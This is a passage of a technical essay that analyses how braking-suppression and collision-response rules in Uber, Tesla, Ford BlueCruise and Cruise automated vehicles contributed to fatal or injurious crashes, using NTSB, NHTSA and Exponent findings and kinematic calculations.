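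A slower car would also have arrived later, giving her more time to get out of the way. Police measurements cited by Green put the impact 8.14 feet into the car's lane, slightly right of centre. If the car was about 2 metres wide and centred in the lane, she needed to walk at least another 0.6 metres to reach the car's right-hand edge, and further for the back of the bicycle to clear it. Green estimates her speed at 6.3 feet per second (1.9 metres per second), faster than the 1.6 metres per second that the NTSB's road measurements suggest. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have delayed the car by 0.44 seconds, enough for her to walk 0.7 to 0.85 metres. That might have turned the collision into a glancing blow. Under the old jerk limit, the delay would have been about 0.04 seconds, and she would have walked only 6 or 7 centimetres further.

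### Why removing the delay was not enough

If Uber had removed only the one-second hold, the software would have immediately checked whether the car could avoid the collision within its limits. The car could not, so the software would have sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown one second earlier, without any hard braking. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably not have helped much either, because the operator took about a second to start steering after looking up, and about 1.7 seconds to brake.

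Allowing mitigation braking but keeping the hold would have been no better. With 3.6 metres left, even instant braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph. If Uber had removed the hold and allowed mitigation braking but kept the old jerk limit, the impact speed would have been between 31 and 35 mph. A large reduction would have required a higher jerk limit as well.

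For a hazard this close, the jerk limit made Uber's emergency braking roughly as weak as normal braking. The brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum, and a car at 43 mph covers 27 metres in that time if it doesn't slow down. Braking steadily at 3 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency, about as firmly as a driver making an ordinary stop, would also have resulted in an impact at about 35 mph. The limit receives little attention in accounts of the crash, perhaps because it sounds like a detail of ride comfort.

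Estimates published in 2018 left out the time the brakes take to reach full force. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes Todd Humphreys as saying the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds. This matches a constant deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared, the emergency threshold in the NTSB's preliminary report. Freethink's *Emergency braking was disabled during self-driving Uber fatality* estimated, from road tests of the same Volvo model, that the car could have slowed from roughly 40 mph to between 14 and 18 mph. It put the pedestrian's risk of death at around 50 per cent at the higher speed and below 5 per cent at the lower speeds.

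Both calculations also assume that the car would still have reached Herzberg after 1.3 seconds. A braking car takes longer to cover the same distance and keeps slowing on the way. With Humphreys's deceleration and the actual distance, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. The two simplifications have opposite effects on the impact speed, so Humphreys's figure is close to the estimate of 23 mph for the later jerk limit.

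### Whether a shorter hold could be justified

The NTSB wrote that briefly suppressing a planned motion "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a developmental system is expected to make errors such as false alarms. But it also found that suppression reduced safety redundancy, particularly when combined with the decision not to use emergency braking to mitigate a crash. Its formal finding that the braking design made road testing riskier concerns that decision rather than the hold.

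The hold gave the software time to check whether a hazard was real. A hazard that was still there after the hold was more likely to be real, but if it was too close to avoid, the software only slowed the car gently. The NTSB's reports give no separate reason for this gentle braking, and concern about false alarms justifies it much less than it justifies the hold.

The hold was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but one second was poorly suited to this. An operator watching the road would probably have seen Herzberg and braked long before the hold began. An operator looking away could hardly look up, understand the situation and brake within a second, especially without an alert.

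Peter Ladkin, whose mailing-list post also criticised the loss of tracking history, thought some possible reasons for suppressing emergency braking were poor, such as not wanting to jolt a chief executive during a test ride. He accepted others, including the risk that a car that often braked unnecessarily would be hit from behind.

In the comments on Brad Templeton's blog post *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, readers debated how long a hold should be. One commenter considered 100 to 300 milliseconds acceptable when a hazard suddenly appears on a clear road, because it is likely to be a perception error. But the commenter thought the hold made no sense in Tempe, where the software had already been tracking a bicycle or unknown object in the next lane and should have been ready for it to move across. With mitigation braking and the later jerk limit, even a 100-millisecond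 hold would have raised the impact speed from 23 to about 26 mph, and a 300-millisecond hold would have raised it to about 31 mph.

Another comment in the thread suggests sounding an alarm and braking mildly during the hold. This seems the better compromise, because mild braking for a false detection is less disruptive than a full emergency stop. If the hazard is real, the car has already lost some speed and the brakes need less time to reach full force.

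### The claim that emergency braking was disabled

Many accounts of the crash say that Uber had simply disabled emergency braking, a claim that goes back to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018. The report cited Uber as saying that emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. It defined such a manoeuvre as a deceleration above 6.5 metres per second squared. It said that 1.3 seconds before impact, the software determined that one was needed, but that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The report stated that its information was preliminary and could be corrected.

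The final report changed all of these points. The limit was 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), the emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the software did sound an alert, but only after the hold. Most importantly, emergency braking was conditional rather than switched off. The software could brake up to the limit when that was enough to prevent a collision, but not just to make one less severe.

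The older version is also easy to confuse with the disabling of Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Fortune's report on the preliminary findings stated that the car's automatic braking system was disabled. Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018) reported that Uber employees had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking so that it would not slow down erratically, but Uber had given that reason for restricting its own software. According to the NTSB's final report, Volvo's system was switched off because of possible radar interference and because there was no way to prioritise braking commands from two systems.

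Recent papers still repeat the error, long after it was corrected. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says the NTSB found that Uber had disabled its system's emergency braking to minimise clashes with human intervention. It cites the IEEE Spectrum article, but that article describes action suppression and gives false alarms as the reason. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, also says that emergency braking was disabled.

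The difference between the two descriptions changes what engineers should learn from the Tempe crash, even though the car did not brake hard under either. If emergency braking had been off, the remedy would have been to turn it on. But Uber had an emergency braking function, and its conditions excluded the hazards that the software recognised latest, when there was least time for anyone else to act.

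### How Uber removed the hold

According to the NTSB, Uber first shortened the hold to less than a second while testing the effect, and then eliminated it. By the time road testing resumed in December 2018, the software could also brake hard to mitigate a crash, and Uber had raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. The calculations above suggest that these were the right changes to make together. Uber had planned some changes to its system before the crash, but the NTSB does not specify whether they included these.

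Uber told investigators that removing the one-second hold had not led to more false alarms, meaning hard braking for emergencies that did not exist. This is some evidence that a developmental system does not need such a hold to be usable on public roads. But the cars were driving no faster than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near Uber's Pittsburgh headquarters.

Low speed makes false alarms easier to avoid. Under the new limits, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph. Suppose the perception system briefly detects a nonexistent object 20 metres ahead. At 25 mph, the software has about 0.8 seconds to check whether the object disappears before the car must brake as hard as the limits allow. At 45 mph, it has no time to check, because the car already needs more than 20 metres to stop. Driving slowly therefore provides much of the checking time that the hold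 was meant to provide, so the Pittsburgh result is weak evidence of how often the cars would have braked for nothing at the speed they were driving in Tempe.

A short loop also takes the cars past the same buildings, signs and parked vehicles repeatedly, so even a large number of laps covers few of the situations that could trigger a false alarm. The NTSB's automation report attributes the result to Uber's removal of the hold "coupled with other technical and operational changes". The newer perception software may have produced fewer false alarms, which would have hidden any increase caused by removing the hold.

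A stronger test would have run the same software at 45 mph on varied roads and counted needless hard braking per mile for each length of hold. Uber ran something like the first part of that test when it shortened the hold step by step, but the NTSB's reports do not give the mileage or the number of false alarms at any stage.

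## Rules that leave out stopped and crossing vehicles

Uber's one-second hold delayed the response to a hazard that the software had already detected. Some carmakers' rules go further and prevent braking for certain categories of object, or allow it only at lower speeds or on stronger evidence. In five fatal crashes between 2016 and 2024, neither the cruise control nor the emergency braking slowed a Tesla or Ford with partial driving automation before it hit a lorry crossing the road, a roadside barrier or a stopped car at about 70 mph.

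Radar has trouble distinguishing stopped and crossing vehicles from fixed objects along the road. It measures how fast an object approaches along the line of sight. If a car at 70 mph comes up behind a van doing 60, the radar measures a closing speed of 10 mph, which shows that the van is moving. For a stopped car, the closing speed is 70 mph, the same as for every sign, bridge and barrier along the road. It is also 70 mph for a lorry crossing at a right angle, because none of the lorry's own movement is towards or away from the car. NTSB investigators note that, because fixed objects cause false detections, manufacturers may delay or refuse emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only radar has detected.

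### Three Tesla crashes

The Teslas were running Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines lane keeping with Tesla's version of adaptive cruise control (ACC). In the first crash, near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Model S hit the side of a semitrailer at 74 mph as the lorry turned left across the highway. The car's driver died. The NTSB's 2017 report found that Tesla had not designed the car's systems to recognise a lorry crossing its path. Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) were designed to prevent rear-end collisions. Neither reacted, and the cruise control held the car's speed until the impact.

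Almost three years later, in March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, hit a semitrailer in much the same way, as the truck crossed the highway from a driveway. The driver, who died, had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash, and the cruise control kept the car at about 69 mph. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking to react to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

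In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot hit a crash attenuator in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The attenuator, a device that absorbs energy in a collision, stood in front of the end of a concrete barrier, in the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the wedge. The car had been following another vehicle, and once there was none ahead, the cruise control accelerated from about 62 mph towards the 75 mph that the driver had set. The car hit the attenuator at about 71 mph. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the collision avoidance systems to detect an attenuator, so the car did not warn the driver or brake.

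The Mountain View crash is the clearest example of a system leaving an object out. If the software does not count an obstacle as a vehicle ahead, adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls the speed as it would on an empty road and may accelerate towards the obstacle.

Carmakers defend such gaps by saying that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for watching the road. Tesla's owner's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially when the car was traveling over 50 mph and the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary one. But drivers who see a system handle ordinary traffic for hours may stop watching for the cases it doesn't cover. In all of its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, the NTSB found that the probable cause included inattention or distraction resulting from overreliance on the automation.

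### Later investigations of Tesla and others

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and checked more strictly whether the driver was paying attention, but it did not require the cars to brake for anything they had previously ignored. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate.

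The agency has since investigated Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. It opened one investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. Neither centres on a written exclusion like the one for crossing traffic. Tesla began leaving radar out of its new cars in 2021, so those cars do not have to tell a stopped car from a bridge by radar. A camera can still miss a stopped car in poor light.

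Stopped vehicles remain a problem for other systems. In September 2026, Lambert reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA was investigating openpilot, driver assistance software that owners can add to ordinary cars. In the five crashes, cars hit stopped vehicles, killing three people and injuring eleven.

### Ford's rule for stationary vehicles

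The two Ford crashes, in San Antonio on 24 February 2024 and in Philadelphia on 3 March, killed three people in total. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with the first version of BlueCruise. The NTSB found that Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, even if the car detected them. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold for the same rule as 62 mph. Both cars were travelling faster than either threshold.

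Ford defined a stationary vehicle as one that the car's sensors had never classified as moving. The rule therefore applies to a van that stopped before the sensors began tracking it, but not to one that brakes to a halt while they are tracking it. As in Tempe, the response depended on an object's history as well as its position. The rule covered the vehicles that a driver is least likely to expect, such as one broken down in an otherwise empty lane.

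Ford told the NTSB that it used the rule because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stationary vehicles, and unnecessary sudden braking could endanger surrounding traffic. Ford representatives added that a faster car has to choose its target from farther away, where it is more likely to choose the wrong one.

A car braking at an ordinary 3 metres per second squared needs 67 metres to stop from 45 mph, 128 metres from 62 mph and 187 metres from 75 mph. To tell whether an object that far ahead is in the car's lane, the software also has to know exactly where the road goes. On a curve of radius R, the lane at a distance d ahead has shifted sideways by about d²/(2R). The curve at the Philadelphia site had a radius of about 1,750 metres before roadworks tightened it. On such a curve, the shift at 50 metres is 0.7 metres, and an object straight ahead is still in the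 car's lane. At 150 metres the shift is 6.4 metres, nearly two lanes, so an object straight ahead could be on the shoulder or beyond the barrier.

Ford's concern was therefore reasonable, but the rule disabled the response to stationary vehicles at speeds that are normal on US motorways. The speed limit at the San Antonio site was 70 mph, and drivers could use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph and with their hands on the wheel at up to 113 mph. A driver who raised the set speed from 60 to 70 mph would lose the response without any message. The owner's manual warned that ACC was not a crash avoidance system but, according to the NTSB, did not mention this rule.

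NHTSA found a trend of complaints that Ford's ACC had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. Drivers often wrote that they had not expected this, and that they had to brake hard themselves or the car's emergency braking had intervened. Not all of the complaints involve the speed rule, because even below the threshold ACC slowed only if the sensors identified the object as a hazard with enough confidence. It could also fail to slow during a sudden lane change.

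### Why radar and camera had to agree

The rule for stationary vehicles applied only to adaptive cruise control (ACC). According to the owner's manual, automatic emergency braking (AEB) could detect moving or stationary vehicles at any speed from 3 mph to the car's top speed. The software rated its confidence in the combined radar and camera detection from 0 to 5, and AEB required a 5. Forward collision warning (FCW) had no such threshold.

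Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms, but the weaker sensor then limits what the system can detect. Suppose that radar and camera each detect 90 per cent of stopped cars, that each gives a false alarm in one of every thousand situations, and that their errors are independent. If both must report the car, the system detects 81 per cent of stopped cars and gives a false alarm once in a million situations. If the camera detects only 40 per cent of stopped cars at night, the system detects 36 per cent, and even a perfect radar would raise that only to 40 per cent. If either sensor were enough, the system would detect 94 per cent even at night, but it would give about two false alarms per thousand situations, which would make the car undrivable. Ford's confidence scale is surely more complicated than this, but it has the same weakness if it can't reach 5 without the camera.

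Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like those of the two crashes, citing high speed, darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. The wide speed range in the manual was therefore little guide to how AEB would perform at 70 mph at night. The manual warned about poor detection of vehicles without tail lights in the dark, but not specifically about stationary vehicles.

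According to the manual, AEB also had a 50 mph limit for detecting pedestrians and cyclists. In Philadelphia, a man was standing beside the stopped car that the Ford hit at 72 mph. Even if the camera had identified him, the Ford was going faster than the stated range for pedestrian braking.

The tests available when Ford built these cars did not reveal the problem. In the standard scenario with a stopped vehicle ahead, NHTSA's consumer rating programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, both tested AEB at up to 25 mph. NHTSA also tested warnings at up to 45 mph, and the European rating programme Euro NCAP tested AEB at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programmes. Euro NCAP has since begun to test ACC, including its response to a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph, but these tests do not apply to the 2022 model.

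### San Antonio

The first Ford was travelling east on Interstate 10 at 9:48 p.m. when it approached a 1999 Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, traffic was sparse, and the Honda would have been in view for 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

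The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes a driver to be intoxicated. Another driver, ahead of the Ford, avoided the Honda with a quick lane change and gave varying estimates that the crash followed 5 to 15 seconds later. The investigators concluded that this driver's car was not hiding the Honda from the Ford just before the crash.

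In the last five seconds before impact, the Ford's driver looked mostly at the navigation screen and spent at most 0.4 seconds looking at the road. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Ford's driver-monitoring camera had issued two alerts in the last half minute, the second eight seconds before impact.

Two of the car's recorders show that automatic emergency braking was switched on but the car never requested braking. The BlueCruise module, which should have stored what the sensors detected, recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost power. So the investigators do not know whether the radar or the camera detected the Honda, at what distance, or whether the software classified it as stationary.

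### Philadelphia

The second Ford was heading north on Interstate 95 at 3:16 a.m., through roadworks with a speed limit of 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One had been standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

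The road curved to the right over a slight crest, so a driver with an unobstructed view would have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away, or about five seconds at the Ford's speed. But a Hyundai Genesis was ahead of the Ford in the same lane. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers farther on. The NTSB could not establish when the Genesis left the lane, so it could not determine how long the Elantra was visible from the Ford.

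In this crash, the BlueCruise module stored two seconds of pre-impact data, at five readings per second. The table also shows the actual distance to the Elantra, calculated from the Ford's recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed of the Ford | Actual distance to the Elantra | Vehicle ahead, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 mph | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right |
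| 1.8 | 71.0 mph | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 mph | 51 to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 | 71.7 mph | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m (49 feet) ahead |
| 0.2 | 72.0 mph | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead |
| 0 | 72.3 mph | 0 m | Stationary; collision warning requested since the previous reading |

The moving vehicle was almost certainly the Genesis, which by then was in the centre lane just beyond the stopped cars. For the next second or so, the module recorded no vehicle ahead. It recorded the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. The request for a collision warning came within the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react.

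The forward camera never registered a threat, although its stored images show the Elantra. The image from one second before impact shows it about 100 feet away, with what appears to be a person standing on its left. The NTSB concluded that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar, and that a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger AEB. The recorded confidence was 0, and the system never requested emergency braking.

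That zero is hard to interpret. The module also recorded a confidence of 0 for the Genesis, which the system was clearly tracking, so the number probably does not measure confidence that an object was there. It may instead measure confidence that the object required emergency braking. In that case, the zero for the Genesis makes sense, because that car was moving out of the way, and the zero for the Elantra means that the system was not close to braking even with the car 6 metres away.

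The request for a warning does not quite fit the published description of the rules either. According to the NTSB, FCW could react to moving objects detected by radar alone, but the Elantra was stationary and the camera had registered no threat. Perhaps the warning rule had exceptions at very short range, or the camera supplied data that the module did not store.

The Ford also sped up slightly, from 70.7 to 72.3 mph in the last 1.2 seconds, while the driver was not touching the accelerator. The change is small, and the NTSB treats the speed as nearly constant. But the increase would be consistent with ACC returning to its set speed after the Genesis had left the lane, a milder version of what happened in Mountain View.

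### Did the cruise control rule cause the crashes?

The rule could have made a difference only if the car detected the stopped vehicle early enough to slow down and ACC ignored it solely because of the speed. The Philadelphia data do not show that both conditions were met. When the module recorded the Elantra, only 13 metres remained. ACC braking at 3 metres per second squared over that distance would have reduced the impact speed by about 3 mph. Even emergency braking at 1 g, reaching full force in 0.2 seconds, would have reduced it only to about 65 mph.

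Late detection is therefore enough to explain the absence of useful braking, without the rule. However, the radar might have detected the Elantra earlier, during the second in which the module recorded no vehicle. The module stored only the object that the software had selected as the vehicle ahead, and the software might have passed over the Elantra because it was stationary and the Ford was going too fast. This is less likely because the module did record the Elantra as a stationary vehicle at 0.4 seconds, when the Ford was well above the threshold. The software therefore did not exclude all stationary vehicles from the record, though it could still have excluded more distant ones.

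The Elantra did fall under the rule. Its airbag module shows it had been stationary for at least five seconds before the crash. It could not have been in the Ford's view for much longer than that, so the Ford's sensors probably never detected it moving. If they had detected it as soon as the Genesis was clear, 1.8 seconds before impact, the rule would have mattered somewhat. ACC braking at 3 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 58 mph. AEB at 1 g could have stopped the Ford almost exactly at the Elantra's bumper. If the system had first taken half a second to confirm the detection, AEB would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph.

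At the posted limit of 45 mph, the Elantra would have been in view for nearly eight seconds instead of five, and the rule for stationary vehicles would not have applied. The NTSB concluded that FCW and AEB would also have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or reduce the severity of the crash at that speed. Ford offered a version of ACC that adjusts to the speed limit, but BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in Philadelphia. At 65 mph, ACC could still have responded to a stationary vehicle according to the NTSB's account of the threshold, but not according to NHTSA's.

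The rule is more likely to have mattered in San Antonio, where the road was straight and lit and no other vehicle blocked the view in the last seconds. The Philadelphia module was designed to report vehicles up to 150 metres ahead. If the Ford in San Antonio had detected the Honda at that distance and ACC had braked at 3 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been about 33 mph, compared with about 51 mph if it had detected the Honda at 100 metres. But there is no detection data from this crash, and AEB's failure to react suggests that the sensors may not have recognised the Honda at all, in which case the rule would have had no detection to suppress.

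In both crashes, the NTSB put the driver's failure to respond first in the probable cause, and it did not name the rule in either. In San Antonio, it listed as a contributing factor that the partial automation, including AEB, was unable to detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, where the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, it listed the excessive speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed management properly with BlueCruise. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the Philadelphia driver had been charged with homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

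Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because such a system can hit a stopped car without any part failing. ACC was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles at that speed, and Ford did not expect AEB to recognise one in those conditions. The issue is whether a car should steer itself hands-free at a speed where neither function is reliable. The NTSB recommended that federal guidelines for partial automation include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do.

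### What braking from 146 feet would have achieved

The NTSB estimated what a better automatic emergency braking system could have done in the San Antonio crash. It based the estimate on the new federal rule for these systems, which requires cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. A car at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet (44.5 metres) away, assuming it decelerates at 1 g and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force. The NTSB estimated that a car at 74 mph that started braking at the same distance would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph.

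It may seem surprising that only 12 mph of extra speed leaves 39 mph at impact. The reason is that braking with a given force over a given distance removes a fixed amount of energy, and energy depends on the square of the speed. If the distance is just enough to stop from a speed u, a car that starts at a higher speed v hits the obstacle at

√(v² − u²).

With v = 74 and u = 62, this gives about 40 mph. Including the time the brakes take to reach full force would change the result by 1 or 2 mph, depending on how it is modeled, so the calculation supports the NTSB's figure.

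The reduction in speed would have made serious or fatal injury much less likely. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data in which the risk of such injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 per cent at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph. Those figures are averages, and the Honda was a 25-year-old car that the Ford partly slid under, so its driver's risk at 39 mph might have been higher.

The estimate assumes that the system recognises the stopped car at 146 feet, which at 74 mph is about 1.3 seconds before impact. In Philadelphia, the module recorded the Elantra at 49 feet. A stronger brake command would not have made up for that shorter distance; the car needed to detect the Elantra sooner or brake on weaker evidence. The new standard also does not guarantee the estimated result, because between 62 and 90 mph it requires AEB to activate but does not specify how much it must reduce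 the speed.

### The federal investigation of BlueCruise

NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise in April 2024, after learning of the two fatal crashes. In January 2025, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can precede a recall request. The investigation, EA25001, covered an estimated 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024.

By then, NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, but these involved a much larger group of about 2.5 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles, most of which had only the hands-on system. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane, two of them involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise. According to the agency, the limited detection of stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the collisions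 and in several similar near misses. It did not attribute any particular crash to the speed rule.

NHTSA then asked Ford to justify the rule. In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), a letter of 18 June, the agency defined the alleged defect as BlueCruise's failure to prevent a collision with something ahead of the car or make it less severe. This definition applies even if the system worked as Ford intended. The agency requested all internal documents about design choices that restrict braking according to the car's speed or the type of hazard. It also asked Ford to explain the sensor limitations behind those choices, the engineering reasons for each threshold, the alternatives the company had considered and any changes since.

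Another request covers how BlueCruise should perform when it approaches a hazard in its lane, and how its performance depends on the closing speed, the lighting, the hazard's position and whether its tail lights or hazard lights are on. Ford also had to supply its test data. These data could help establish how far away a Mach-E normally detects a stopped car at night, which the crash records cannot show. If that distance is usually 150 metres, the speed rule discards useful information, but if it is usually 20 metres, removing the rule would achieve little.

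NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall since then. When the NTSB presented its findings at the end of March 2026, CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight* still referred to ongoing federal investigations.

The cars in both fatal crashes had BlueCruise 1.0, so the thresholds that the investigators described may not apply to newer versions. In December 2026, the latest version was 1.4, and drivers had covered a billion miles hands-free (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). That total doesn't show how often a driver had to brake for a stationary vehicle, so it is little evidence about the rule for such vehicles. A second generation, developed by Ford's subsidiary Latitude AI, is due in a new electric pickup in 2027 (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System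 Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*).

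## Choosing a manoeuvre after an impact

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision, and this rule made the stopped car move again. The rules in the Uber and Ford cars restricted braking instead.

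Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit, saying that the company had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise and General Motors then commissioned an inquiry. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms were working for Cruise, and a commentary on the report by Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as known for working with defendants. The public version of the annex leaves out much of the section on collision responses. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault, and attributed the second movement to a misjudgement by the driving system. This main conclusion is more credible because it is unfavourable to Cruise.

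### From the crosswalk to the impact

The empty taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the taxi's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and carried her on its bonnet and roof before she fell into the taxi's lane.

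The safety engineer Philip Koopman merged the timelines in the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The table gives the main steps, timed from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | Speed of the taxi | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | About 6 mph | Software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the taxi's lane; the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | About 15 mph | Predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
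| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | 17.6 mph | Software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | Software commands braking and steering because the space ahead is occupied |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her; software registers a side collision |
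| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 mph | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Slowing afterwards | A mismatch in wheel rotation ends the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop, about 20 feet (6 metres) farther on |

The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. Its predictions for her and the Nissan implied a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path. It therefore did not anticipate that the Nissan might throw her into the next lane. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi held its speed for about a second and then accelerated slightly.

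Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if the software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 6.55 metres takes a steady deceleration of about 5.2 metres per second squared, or somewhat more allowing for brake delay. The taxi later reached a peak of 1.17 g. Exponent nevertheless says in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last chance to brake in time.

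Exponent has a stronger case when it compares the taxi with a human driver. It estimates that drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so few could have stopped in time after she landed. But it also concludes that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

### How the software decided to pull over

The annex describes the collision procedure in enough detail to follow its main steps:

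1. The software compares several streams of data with a threshold that changes with the circumstances. If they exceed it, the software assumes that a collision has occurred.
2. It sorts the other party into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users, meaning people outside vehicles. Any smaller object that it can't identify goes into the second group.
3. It estimates whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, using the tracked position of the object just before contact.
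4. It ranks the severity by the likelihood of injury and selects a response. In this crash, a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is. A side collision led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road and parks.

The second step was well designed for unreliable perception, because Cruise's software treated unidentified objects as people. Exponent therefore concludes that the unstable classification of the pedestrian did not affect the car's response. Uber's software in Tempe had assumed that unidentified objects would stay where they were.

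The software made its mistake in the third step. Just before impact, the pedestrian was so close to the taxi that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and so registered a side collision.

The unredacted parts of the annex contain no "unknown" option for the location of an impact, though the redacted parts may. With such an option, Cruise could have treated uncertain locations as cautiously as it treated unidentified objects. In this crash, the software detected the pedestrian inconsistently, so it had little basis for a confident estimate of the impact's location.

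Other parts of the system also had evidence against a simple side collision. The software had just braked for something in front of the taxi, although it had also steered slightly to the right, so a glancing blow to the left side was still possible. The left front wheel then ran over the pedestrian, and the anti-lock brakes activated. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not identify or track them.

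The taxi would not have moved without a second error. It was already in the outermost lane, as an outermost lane stop requires, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software classified the taxi as not yet in an acceptable place to stop. With a correct map, the wrong collision label would probably have done no harm. Koopman argues that any such system must tolerate map errors because they are inevitable.

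The taxi stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over. A longer wait could have protected the pedestrian, although waiting was dangerous in the Uber crash, where the car was still moving.

### How the dragging ended

The taxi dragged the pedestrian for about seven seconds. Her body resisted the movement, which made the left front wheel spin, and the left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from the other wheels'. After four seconds, this mismatch put the taxi into a degraded state, a mode Cruise had designed for malfunctions.

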